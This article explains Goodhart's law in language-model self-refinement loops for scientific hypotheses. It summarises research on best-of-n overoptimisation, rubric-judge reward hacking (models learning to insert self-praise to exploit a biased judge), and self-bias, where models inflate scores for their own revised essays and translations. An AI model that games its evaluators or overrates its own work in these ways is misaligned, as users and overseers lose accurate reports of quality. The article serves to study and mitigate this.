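# Goodhart's law when a language model critiques and revises its own scientific work

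## Self-refinement loops, proxy scores and Goodhart's law

In a self-refinement loop, a language model writes something, receives a critique of it from a model, revises it and repeats the process. People use these loops on code, emails and mathematics problems, and researchers also use them on scientific hypotheses. Hypotheses are harder because nobody can look up whether a new one is correct. The loop therefore optimises a proxy score, a number that a model can supply immediately, such as a mark out of ten for novelty. The score stands in for what users want, which is science that is true, new and important. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. In these loops it appears as reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises without a matching rise in what it stands for.

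### The loop step by step

The generator, which is a model or a role played by one, writes a draft, and a judge scores it. A judge that also gives written feedback is called a critic, and many systems use a single prompt to get both the score and the feedback. The generator then receives the draft and the critique and writes a new version, which goes back to the judge. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, when the score passes a threshold, or when the critic reports no more faults.

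Self-Refine, published by Aman Madaan and colleagues in 2023, gave the method its standard form. Inspired by how people revise their own drafts, they had one model write an output, critique it and revise it, with no further training. They tested this on seven tasks, including replying in a dialogue, making code faster or more readable, reversing the sentiment of a review and solving school mathematics problems. On average, the refined outputs beat the same model's first attempts by about 20 percentage points. The exception was mathematics, which showed almost no gain because the model seldom detected the errors in its answers.

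Later work suggests that exception is closer to the rule for tasks with a right answer. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and reported that models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a nine-model study of literary translation in which refinement improved fluency, style and terminology but did much less for faithfulness to the original. The refined texts drifted towards the refining model's own style. Some of the early gains may also have come from the prompts. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) used Self-Refine as a baseline with deliberately generic feedback prompts, on the ground that task-specific information can inflate performance. Such information can tell the critic which faults to look for.

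### Two rounds on an invented hypothesis

Suppose somebody asks a model why people who sleep little catch more colds. (The hypotheses, scores and probabilities in this example are made up.) The first draft proposes that short sleep weakens the immune response in the nose. An immunologist might give that an even chance of being true. The judge gives it 3 out of 10 for novelty, and the critique is that the hypothesis should be less obvious.

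In the first revision, the hypothesis is that short sleep changes the bacteria in the nose, and that the changed bacteria help cold viruses attach to the nasal lining. The novelty score rises to 6, but the new hypothesis is true only if both claims are. If the immunologist gives the first claim a 40% chance, and the second a 30% chance if the first is true, the hypothesis has a 12% chance of being true. The next critique is that explanations involving bacteria have become common and that the mechanism should be more specific and surprising. The second revision keeps both claims and adds that the bacteria release a molecule that makes the lining grow extra receptors for the virus, and that this happens only in people whose body clocks run late. The score rises to 9. If each of these two additions has a 25% chance of being true given the claims before it, the probability of the whole hypothesis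 falls to 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0075, or less than 1%.

The loop made the hypothesis less likely to be true in two ways. It moved away from an explanation that was obvious partly because evidence supports it, and then it added conditions. Adding conditions cannot make a hypothesis more probable, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which can never exceed P(A). Asking the judge for a plausibility score as well might not help much, because a named molecule and a receptor make the story seem more complete.

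An unlikely hypothesis can still deserve a test if the test is cheap or a positive result would be very valuable. But the user sees the score of 9 and not the probability of 0.0075. Not every critique lowers a hypothesis's probability. If the critique had included the question of which measurement would distinguish the bacterial explanation from the immune one, the revision could have made the hypothesis easier to test without making it less likely to be true.

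### Truth, novelty and significance

A single score for "quality" merges truth, novelty and importance, although people check these in different ways and on very different timescales. The first draft about sleep may well have been true, but it was certainly not new. A count of the bacteria in one volunteer's nose on one day would be true and new, but unimportant.

The time needed to check whether a claim is true depends on the evidence it requires. Software tests or a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can settle some claims in minutes, while a laboratory experiment takes weeks or months and a clinical trial takes years. Novelty depends on what others have already published, which a specialist can search in hours or days. Finding an old paper with the same idea shows that the idea is not new, but finding nothing may only mean that earlier authors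 used different words. Significance takes the longest to judge because it depends on whether other scientists build on the result, which can take decades.

The research literature does not always keep the three apart. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, ask two things of an idea, novelty and "valueness", and the second covers correctness, plausibility, feasibility and usefulness together. One of the automated measures in their survey merges even more. It converts texts into points in a mathematical space, where similar texts lie close together, and computes

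Overall Novelty = (HD × CI) / CD

Here HD is the idea's average distance from the five most similar older abstracts, CI is the average citation count of the five most similar contemporary papers, and CD is the idea's distance from those contemporary papers. An idea therefore scores well when it is far from older work and close to recent, highly cited work. The score reflects both novelty and fashion, but it does not measure whether the idea is true. Shahhosseini and colleagues add that such distance measures make ideas in crowded fields look less novel than ideas in sparse ones.

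Chen and colleagues treat significance as a further, separate problem. Judging whether a research direction is sound resembles checking an answer, but deciding which questions deserve an answer comes first. A loop with an accurate judge can keep producing excellent work on a question that is no longer worth asking.

When a self-refinement loop runs dozens of rounds in an afternoon, clinical trials and the eventual judgment of a scientific field are too slow to score each round. Shahhosseini and colleagues call evaluation a major bottleneck because there are too few experts, and computed metrics are fast but crude compared with expert judgment. A language model can judge work on any subject within seconds and give reasons, so builders often use one as the judge despite its biases.

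### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money, which they hoped to manage more directly. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked.

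Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. It holds that a regularity seen in statistics tends to break down when people put pressure on it in order to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976 and lists his "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first paper to refer to the law. Goodhart did not expect the law to last. In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

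The more familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about auditing British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin on the history of accountability.

Strathern's version is easier to remember, but Goodhart's fits a self-refinement loop more exactly. The regularity is the correlation between a judge's scores and the quality of ordinary hypotheses, which were written without that judge in mind. The pressure comes from revising hypotheses to raise those scores. Even if a judge agrees well with experts on a sample of published work, that is weak evidence that it can reliably score hypotheses that a loop has spent ten rounds fitting to it.

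Goodhart's own explanation relied on motives. People adjust their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities that set it may overlook the manipulation because they also like to report success. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the idea to statistical prediction. In its model, a prediction rule is trained on unmanipulated data and then goes wrong because people later alter the facts about themselves that the rule relies on. A self-refinement loop can go wrong without such motives because it keeps whichever draft scores higher, even when the higher score is a mistake.

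Proxy scores can still be useful. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric that can improve a system until people use it so heavily that further optimisation does nothing or does harm. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) is part of a line of work that tries to establish formally when optimising a proxy serves the intended goal and when it damages it. How far a particular loop can go before further optimisation stops helping depends partly on how hard it optimises the proxy.

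### Three ways of applying pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard a procedure pushes outputs towards a high score. A loop can apply it by revising one output, by selecting among many, or by training the model on the scores.

Revision works on a single draft, and the optimization pressure grows with the number of rounds. Shahhosseini and colleagues compare revision to hill-climbing, a search that always steps upward and so may get stuck on a small hill near a much higher one. Because the generator reads the critic's objections, it can answer them with a real change or just a reassuring sentence.

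Selection chooses among drafts without changing them. In best-of-n selection, the generator produces n candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so the selection pressure grows with n. The winning score can be inflated even if the generator never sees it, because the winner of a large field tends to be a candidate that the judge overrated. Many systems combine selection with revision. For example, MOOSE-Chem2, which proposes hypotheses in chemistry, develops several candidates in parallel and scores them. Searches that keep only the top few candidates after each round permanently discard good ideas that score badly early on.

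Training goes further than revision by adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that highly scored outputs become more likely. CycleResearcher, a system that writes research papers, is trained this way on scores from CycleReviewer, a second model that simulates peer review. The pressure grows with the number of training steps. Chen and colleagues point out that changes to the weights remain after the session ends, whereas a refined output does not. If a judge overrates confident prose, revision may spoil one hypothesis, but training on that judge's scores can make the model write that way in every later hypothesis, including those that nobody scores.

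### How far the judge stands from the generator

Loops also differ in how much the judge has in common with the generator. From closest to furthest, the usual arrangements are these:

- The same conversation. The model judges a draft with its own earlier reasoning still in view, including the arguments that led it to write the draft in the first place.
- The same model in a fresh conversation. The earlier reasoning is gone, but the weights are identical, and with them the gaps in knowledge and the tastes in style. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, can survive this step.
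- Another model of the same family. The weights differ, although one developer built both models, often from much the same data and with similar training methods.
- A model of another family. A different developer made different choices, but both models have probably read many of the same papers and web pages.
- No model at all. An experiment, a proof checker, a set of measured data or a human expert decides.

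Shared error, where the generator and judge make the same mistake, becomes less of a problem along this list. Chen and colleagues explain that when the two share weights, their biases are correlated, and if the reward also depends on the model's confidence, the loop most strongly rewards the mistakes the model is most sure about. A second model may catch some of these mistakes, but Shahhosseini and colleagues warn that generators can learn to exploit systematic weaknesses in a separate judge too.

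Chen and colleagues rank signals by reliability, with formal proof checkers first, followed by the results of running code, models acting as judges, and a model's confidence in its own work. They found that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement roughly follows this order, though they present this as a pattern across the literature, not a measured law. They also cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers went through ten rounds of self-critique with no outside information. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%. That drop is ambiguous on its own, since a text with nothing left to fix would also stop changing. The stronger evidence is that a single verification step in the third round got the revisions moving again.

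The measurements at the far end of the list are all external checks, meaning that their results do not depend on the judgement of the model being optimised. Even an external check can become a target. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, and a loop that receives the test results every round will find such programs if they exist. A held-out check guards against this. Its results are never used as feedback or to choose which draft to keep, so the loop cannot optimise against them.

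## Why selecting for an imperfect score inflates it

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law by what makes the proxy diverge from the goal. The inflated scores of best-of-n winners are an example of the simplest variant, regressional Goodhart.

### The four variants

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Even if the judge is right on average, a candidate can get the top score because it is good or because the judge erred in its favour, and usually for both reasons. Suppose a judge scores 100 hypotheses about sleep and colds, and its scores are off by about a point in either direction. The hypothesis with the highest score is probably better than most, but the judge has probably overrated it too. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors.

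Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation produces candidates unlike those on which the proxy worked. In published papers, a detailed mechanism often reflects years of work on a subject, so a judge may have learned that more detail means a better hypothesis. But after ten rounds of revision, a hypothesis may name a dozen molecules, and further detail only makes it less likely to be true. The judge's rule may fail because it was always a simplification that held only for the amount of detail in real papers. In other cases the relationship itself changes at the extremes, as the one between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

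Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is changed without changing what made it a good indicator. Scientists who know a field well tend to cite the relevant papers, so good citations tend to accompany good hypotheses. If a critic asks for more citations, the generator can add twenty without gaining the knowledge that citations usually indicate. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

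Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. If a funder ranks research proposals with a language model, an applicant can revise her hypothesis using the same model until it scores well. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the incentive creates the adversary. In the (possibly untrue) story behind the "cobra effect", British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Training a generator on a judge's scores can have a similar result, because the training reinforces whatever output the judge scores highly.

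### Choosing the best of 10 or 100

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart is

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An average hypothesis has a quality of 0, and only about one in 44 exceeds 2. The variances add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 lies 2.51 above it. The best of 10 candidates therefore has an average score of 1.54 × √2 = 2.18, and the best of 100 has an average score of 2.51 × √2 = 3.55.

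Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a formula for how much of such a score is real. With both means at 0, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of the score is quality. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average quality of 1.09, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 1.77. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the selected candidate's average score by 1.37 but its quality by only half as much, so the score overstates quality by more.

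Someone who knew both variances could correct for this by halving the winning score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics supplies this kind of correction. But nobody knows the variance of a novelty judge's error until they compare its scores with an external check.

Some of the error may also be removable. If a judge scores the same hypothesis several times, averaging the scores reduces the part of the error that varies between readings. It does not reduce stable errors, such as those caused by a preference for long words or a gap in the judge's knowledge. Suppose half of the error variance is random noise and half is stable. Averaging a very large number of readings then leaves an error variance of 0.5, and the best of 100 candidates has an average score of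 3.07 and an average quality of 2.05, compared with a quality of 2.51 under a perfect judge. If all of the error were stable, a thousand readings would leave the quality at 1.77, and their close agreement would make the judge look reliable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that panels have a similar problem, because the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that they all share.

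Stable error does not harm selection if it is the same for every candidate. As Wahi points out, a judge that adds a constant to every score still ranks the candidates correctly. Selection depends on how well the judge separates competing candidates, and the usual measures of a judge's accuracy can fail to show this.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that agreement was about which prompts had received good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the answer the judge scored highest out of four captured 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. The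 normal model predicts a similar 27%, because in that model the share captured equals the correlation. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since the judge gave equal scores in two thirds of its comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share captured from 21% to 61%. A novelty judge could likewise be good at telling an exciting field from a dull one and still choose badly among ten versions of one hypothesis.

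### Why quality can fall

In the normal model, the winning score is inflated, but quality still rises as the number of candidates grows, although more and more slowly. More selection would lower quality only if there were some further cause.

Rare but very large errors can produce one. Suppose the judge works as before, except that one hypothesis in 1,000, regardless of its quality, happens to contain a phrase that makes the judge add 20 points. These are the averages for the winning candidate:

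| Candidates | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with rare large errors | Quality, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.35 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.12 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 14.58 | 0.97 |

The phrase almost never appears among 10 candidate hypotheses. Among 1,000, it appears at least once in 63% of searches, and whenever it appears, a hypothesis containing it wins. Searching through 1,000 candidates therefore gives worse results than searching through 10. Someone who tested this judge on 50 hypotheses would probably not notice the problem.

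In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, assuming that errors have no size limit and are independent of quality. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. If the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stronger sense and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings the selected candidates' average quality back to that of an unselected candidate. If the error's tail is sufficiently light, average quality instead rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

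Kwa and colleagues then examined two open-source reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to give an output a single score. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A judge that marks out of ten can only make errors of limited size. But it could still produce a decline like the one in the table, because the faulty hypothesis only has to score higher than the others.

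Heavy tails return quality to where it started, and a trade-off between what scores well and what is good can push it lower. If a proposal has a limit of 200 words, every sentence that makes the idea sound new leaves less room to describe how to test it. The normal model can represent this with an error that tends to be high when quality is low. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of 4.04 and an average quality of −0.31, which is lower than a random choice would give on average.

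The remaining cause is extremal Goodhart, in which the judge is accurate on ordinary candidates but the search selects candidates unlike them. The causes can also combine, so quality need not follow one particular curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) identifies four possibilities for selection methods such as best-of-n: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

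### The overoptimisation curves

Finding out which of these happens requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the results. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

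They applied the pressure in two ways, with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning, a way of training the generator on the scores. To measure how far each method had moved the generator from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimisation and Q(x) is its probability before. The divergence is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

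With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and R as the gold score relative to the unoptimised generator, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term bends the curve downwards. The normal model helps explain the early gains. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly like √(2 log n), and d grows at nearly the same rate, so normal errors alone would give a nearly straight line. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and they think extremal Goodhart causes most of the downturn.

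The gold score's curve for best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising past both peaks, so a person who sees only that score can't tell that the gold score is falling. A small improvement in the proxy can allow much more selection. If the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, the gold score starts to fall after about 150 candidates, but halving β moves the peak to d = 4, or about 24 million candidates.

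Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A generator five times as large gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so we cannot use KL divergence to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

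One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment measures the gap between the two models, so it can't reveal errors that both make. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

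### Retests with newer models and judges

The downturn also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts, which the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

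Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates to find out how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, the gain grows roughly like the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or the KL divergence. Once the divergence exceeds log M, the proxy has no more information about quality for further optimisation to use. The experiments agreed with the predicted dependence on √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well. The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

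The judge in a self-refinement loop is usually a language model that scores answers against written criteria, and neither experiment used one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with such a judge, which they deliberately biased to add 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a certain layout or self-praise. They also recorded the score without this bonus. In six of eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never began to exploit the bias, possibly because the rewarded feature was too rare in its answers.

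The model took 478 training steps to start exploiting the judge's bias toward self-praise on an instruction-following task, longer than for any other bias. Early in training, answers containing self-praise had been less likely to be good. The model exploited features sooner when they correlated with success. This is a problem for anyone designing a judge, because those features also look like reasonable signs of quality. Self-praise still did the most damage. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training with the clean judge raised the score to 47.4, while training with the judge biased toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

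In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and compared the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three frontier models from different developers. With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off, even though the researchers had not added a bias. In medicine, among the criteria that the weak judge had newly counted as met since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the model was still improving at the last check, and the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

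Even the stronger judge could only apply the criteria it had. When other strong models compared the answers without a list of criteria, they preferred the answers the model gave before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These losses fit a trade-off better than they fit a judge misreading answers, and a more careful judge would not fix them if the criteria leave out accuracy.

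### Unhackable proxies and early stopping

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. If every policy is available, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, apart from the trivial case in which both rank all policies identically.

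Even a proxy that ranks every hypothesis correctly can fail this requirement. Suppose hypotheses A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0. A generator that always proposes B has an expected true value of 2 and an expected proxy score of 1. If it switches to proposing A half the time and C half the time, its expected proxy score rises to 1.5 but its expected true value falls to 1.5. Best-of-n with this proxy would still do no harm, because it always picks the best hypothesis available. The theorem shows that hacking is almost always possible, but whether it happens depends on the search method.

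If the proxy cannot be made safe, the alternative is to limit the search. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a rule for stopping early based on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, which measures how much they differ. The rule kept the true reward from falling in every case tested, but stopping so cautiously gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Khalaf and colleagues instead calculate the best number of candidates for best-of-n, but their method needs a sample of true rewards for calibration. For scientific hypotheses, those are the experimental results or expert verdicts that the judge was supposed to replace.

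Developers often limit training with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty offers less protection when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that a generator can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying very close to its starting point. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective, and proposes limiting changes in how often the system reaches each state. The proof by Kwa and colleagues also covers KL penalties on those frequencies.

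A gentler way to select is to choose at random among the candidates while favouring those with higher scores. This makes an overrated candidate less likely to win, but it does the same to the best candidate. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this method on robot-control models choosing among 75 candidate actions. The method helped modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

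Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge during training. They put the criteria into the model's prompt, let it answer, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, and in all four main runs the signal's best point came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at the final check or the one before it every time.

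## Essays revised by the model that grades them

Reward hacking can happen without training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, where a language model rewrote college application essays five times using its own scores and advice. They paid people to grade the essays, while similar studies from the same period mostly relied on automatic metrics or simulated readers to measure real quality.

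The experiment started with 23 personal essays from 2019, too early for the applicants to have had much help from a language model. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge under different instructions. As judge, it scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. As author, it used the scores and suggestions to write the next version. Both roles had the same rubric, which included sample essays with scores.

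The author and judge took turns in a dialogue. The researchers independently set whether each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations. With 23 essays, that made 92 revision histories per model, each containing the original essay and five revisions.

The 23 human graders had humanities degrees or taught humanities, and had passed a trial on essays of known quality. They used the same rubric as the model. Three of them graded each essay, and none saw two versions from the same revision history, so they couldn't reward a version just for looking like an improvement on the last one.

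### Scores from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the human graders

GPT-3.5 gave the original essays about the same scores as the human graders did. As the essays were revised, its scores rose well above theirs and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for conventions. For depth, details and style, the human scores either stopped improving after one revision or got worse towards the end. Grammar is less a matter of taste than the other items, which may be why repeated revision kept improving it.

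GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less. Human scores lagged behind GPT-4's in the middle rounds and then rose in the later ones, so the two did not move in opposite directions.

In one of GPT-3.5's revision histories, the scores rose although the essay changed little. The essay describes a choral-speaking practice that most of the student's team missed. The judge gave the original a 5 for details and criticized it for lacking vivid sensory descriptions. The first revision mostly swapped words, and it replaced "a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment", which is less vivid. The judge then praised the vivid sensory descriptions and gave the details an 8. It also recommended deeper reflection. The author added two general sentences about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author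 returned the essay unchanged, but the score for details fell from 9 to 7.

Pan and colleagues used two controls to find the cause. In the first, another copy of the same model graded each essay without access to the conversation, and the copy writing the essay never received these scores. For GPT-3.5's essays, the scores stayed close to the human scores. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade the revised essays about as severely as people did, on average, when given only the essays.

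The second control varied whether GPT-3.5 saw one or three earlier rounds as author and as judge, giving four combinations. When author and judge saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was statistically insignificant, even though one of them saw more history than either did in the one-round setting. This evidence is weaker than the first control's because each combination had only 23 starting essays, and a sample that small can miss a real gap.

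### Self-bias in translation, writing and mathematics

Essay grading is subjective, so the graders and GPT-3.5 might simply have had different tastes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (*Pride and Prejudice*, 2024) found similar score inflation in less subjective tasks. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2, Mixtral and DeepSeek on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, on writing text that includes about 30 given concepts, and on mathematics problems. The models critiqued and revised their outputs for up to ten rounds, and kept a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version.

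Xu and colleagues defined self-bias with two statistics. The first is the average overestimate across n outputs:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score)

An average can hide lopsided errors. If a model overrates one output by 9 points and underrates nine others by 1 point each, its bias is 0. The second statistic, called distance skewness, detects this:

Distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

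Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the model's errors on outputs i and j, and the sums run over every i and j. The result is 0 when each overestimate is matched by an underestimate of the same size, and 1 when every error has the same size and direction. In the example with ten outputs, it is 0.44.

Both statistics grew over the rounds. A graduate student graded samples of the Yoruba translations on a 25-point scale, before any revision and after ten rounds. GPT-4's average overestimate rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. Only one person graded the samples, but an automatic comparison with human reference translations gave a similar result.

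In one example, the correct translation describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4's first attempt described four rats that had become diabetic. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but still said the rats had become diabetic. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4's own score improved from −11 to 0, which means a perfect translation.

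The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by an automatic metric. In the writing task, a program checked whether each draft included all the required concepts. About 2% of GPT-3.5's first drafts did, and this rose to about 20% by the fifth round. But the model's own estimate of its progress rose much faster, and the real gains then levelled off.

Some of the growth in bias is probably regressional Goodhart, because the models kept a revision only when they scored it higher. When Xu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B pick its best translation by its own score, its bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Such selection cannot explain the essay results, because in Pan and colleagues' experiment the model writing the essays continued from each new version whether or not its score had improved.

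Selection also cannot explain the results of a test by Xu and colleagues. They took 100 translations from a separate system and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase them without trying to improve them. The quality fell, but all three models' bias rose. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before paraphrasing them.

Accurate outside feedback reduced the bias and improved the translations. The feedback came from InstructScore, a separate model that compared each translation with the human reference and reported each error's location, type and severity, but not its correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 changed the rats to four-month-old mice and corrected their medical history, and the human score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. GPT-4 could therefore repair errors once it knew where they were. The test did not establish whether an ordinary critic could find them without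 a reference translation, and a new scientific hypothesis has no reference answer.

### Shared blind spots, anchoring and self-preference

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge share blind spots. If both misread the rubric in the same way, the author will make changes that worsen the essay and the judge will approve them. But the copy that graded essays without the conversation had the same weights, so blind spots in the weights should have inflated its scores too. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared conversation leads both roles to the same misreading. This would fit both controls, although they did not test it directly.

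Another possibility is anchoring, in which a judge's earlier scores and advice influence its later scores. A judge that has just recommended more reflection may reward two sentences of reflection regardless of what they add. Anchoring explains why removing the conversation helped, but it doesn't easily explain the results of the second control. The judge saw at least one earlier round in all four combinations, so anchoring alone should have inflated the scores in all of them.

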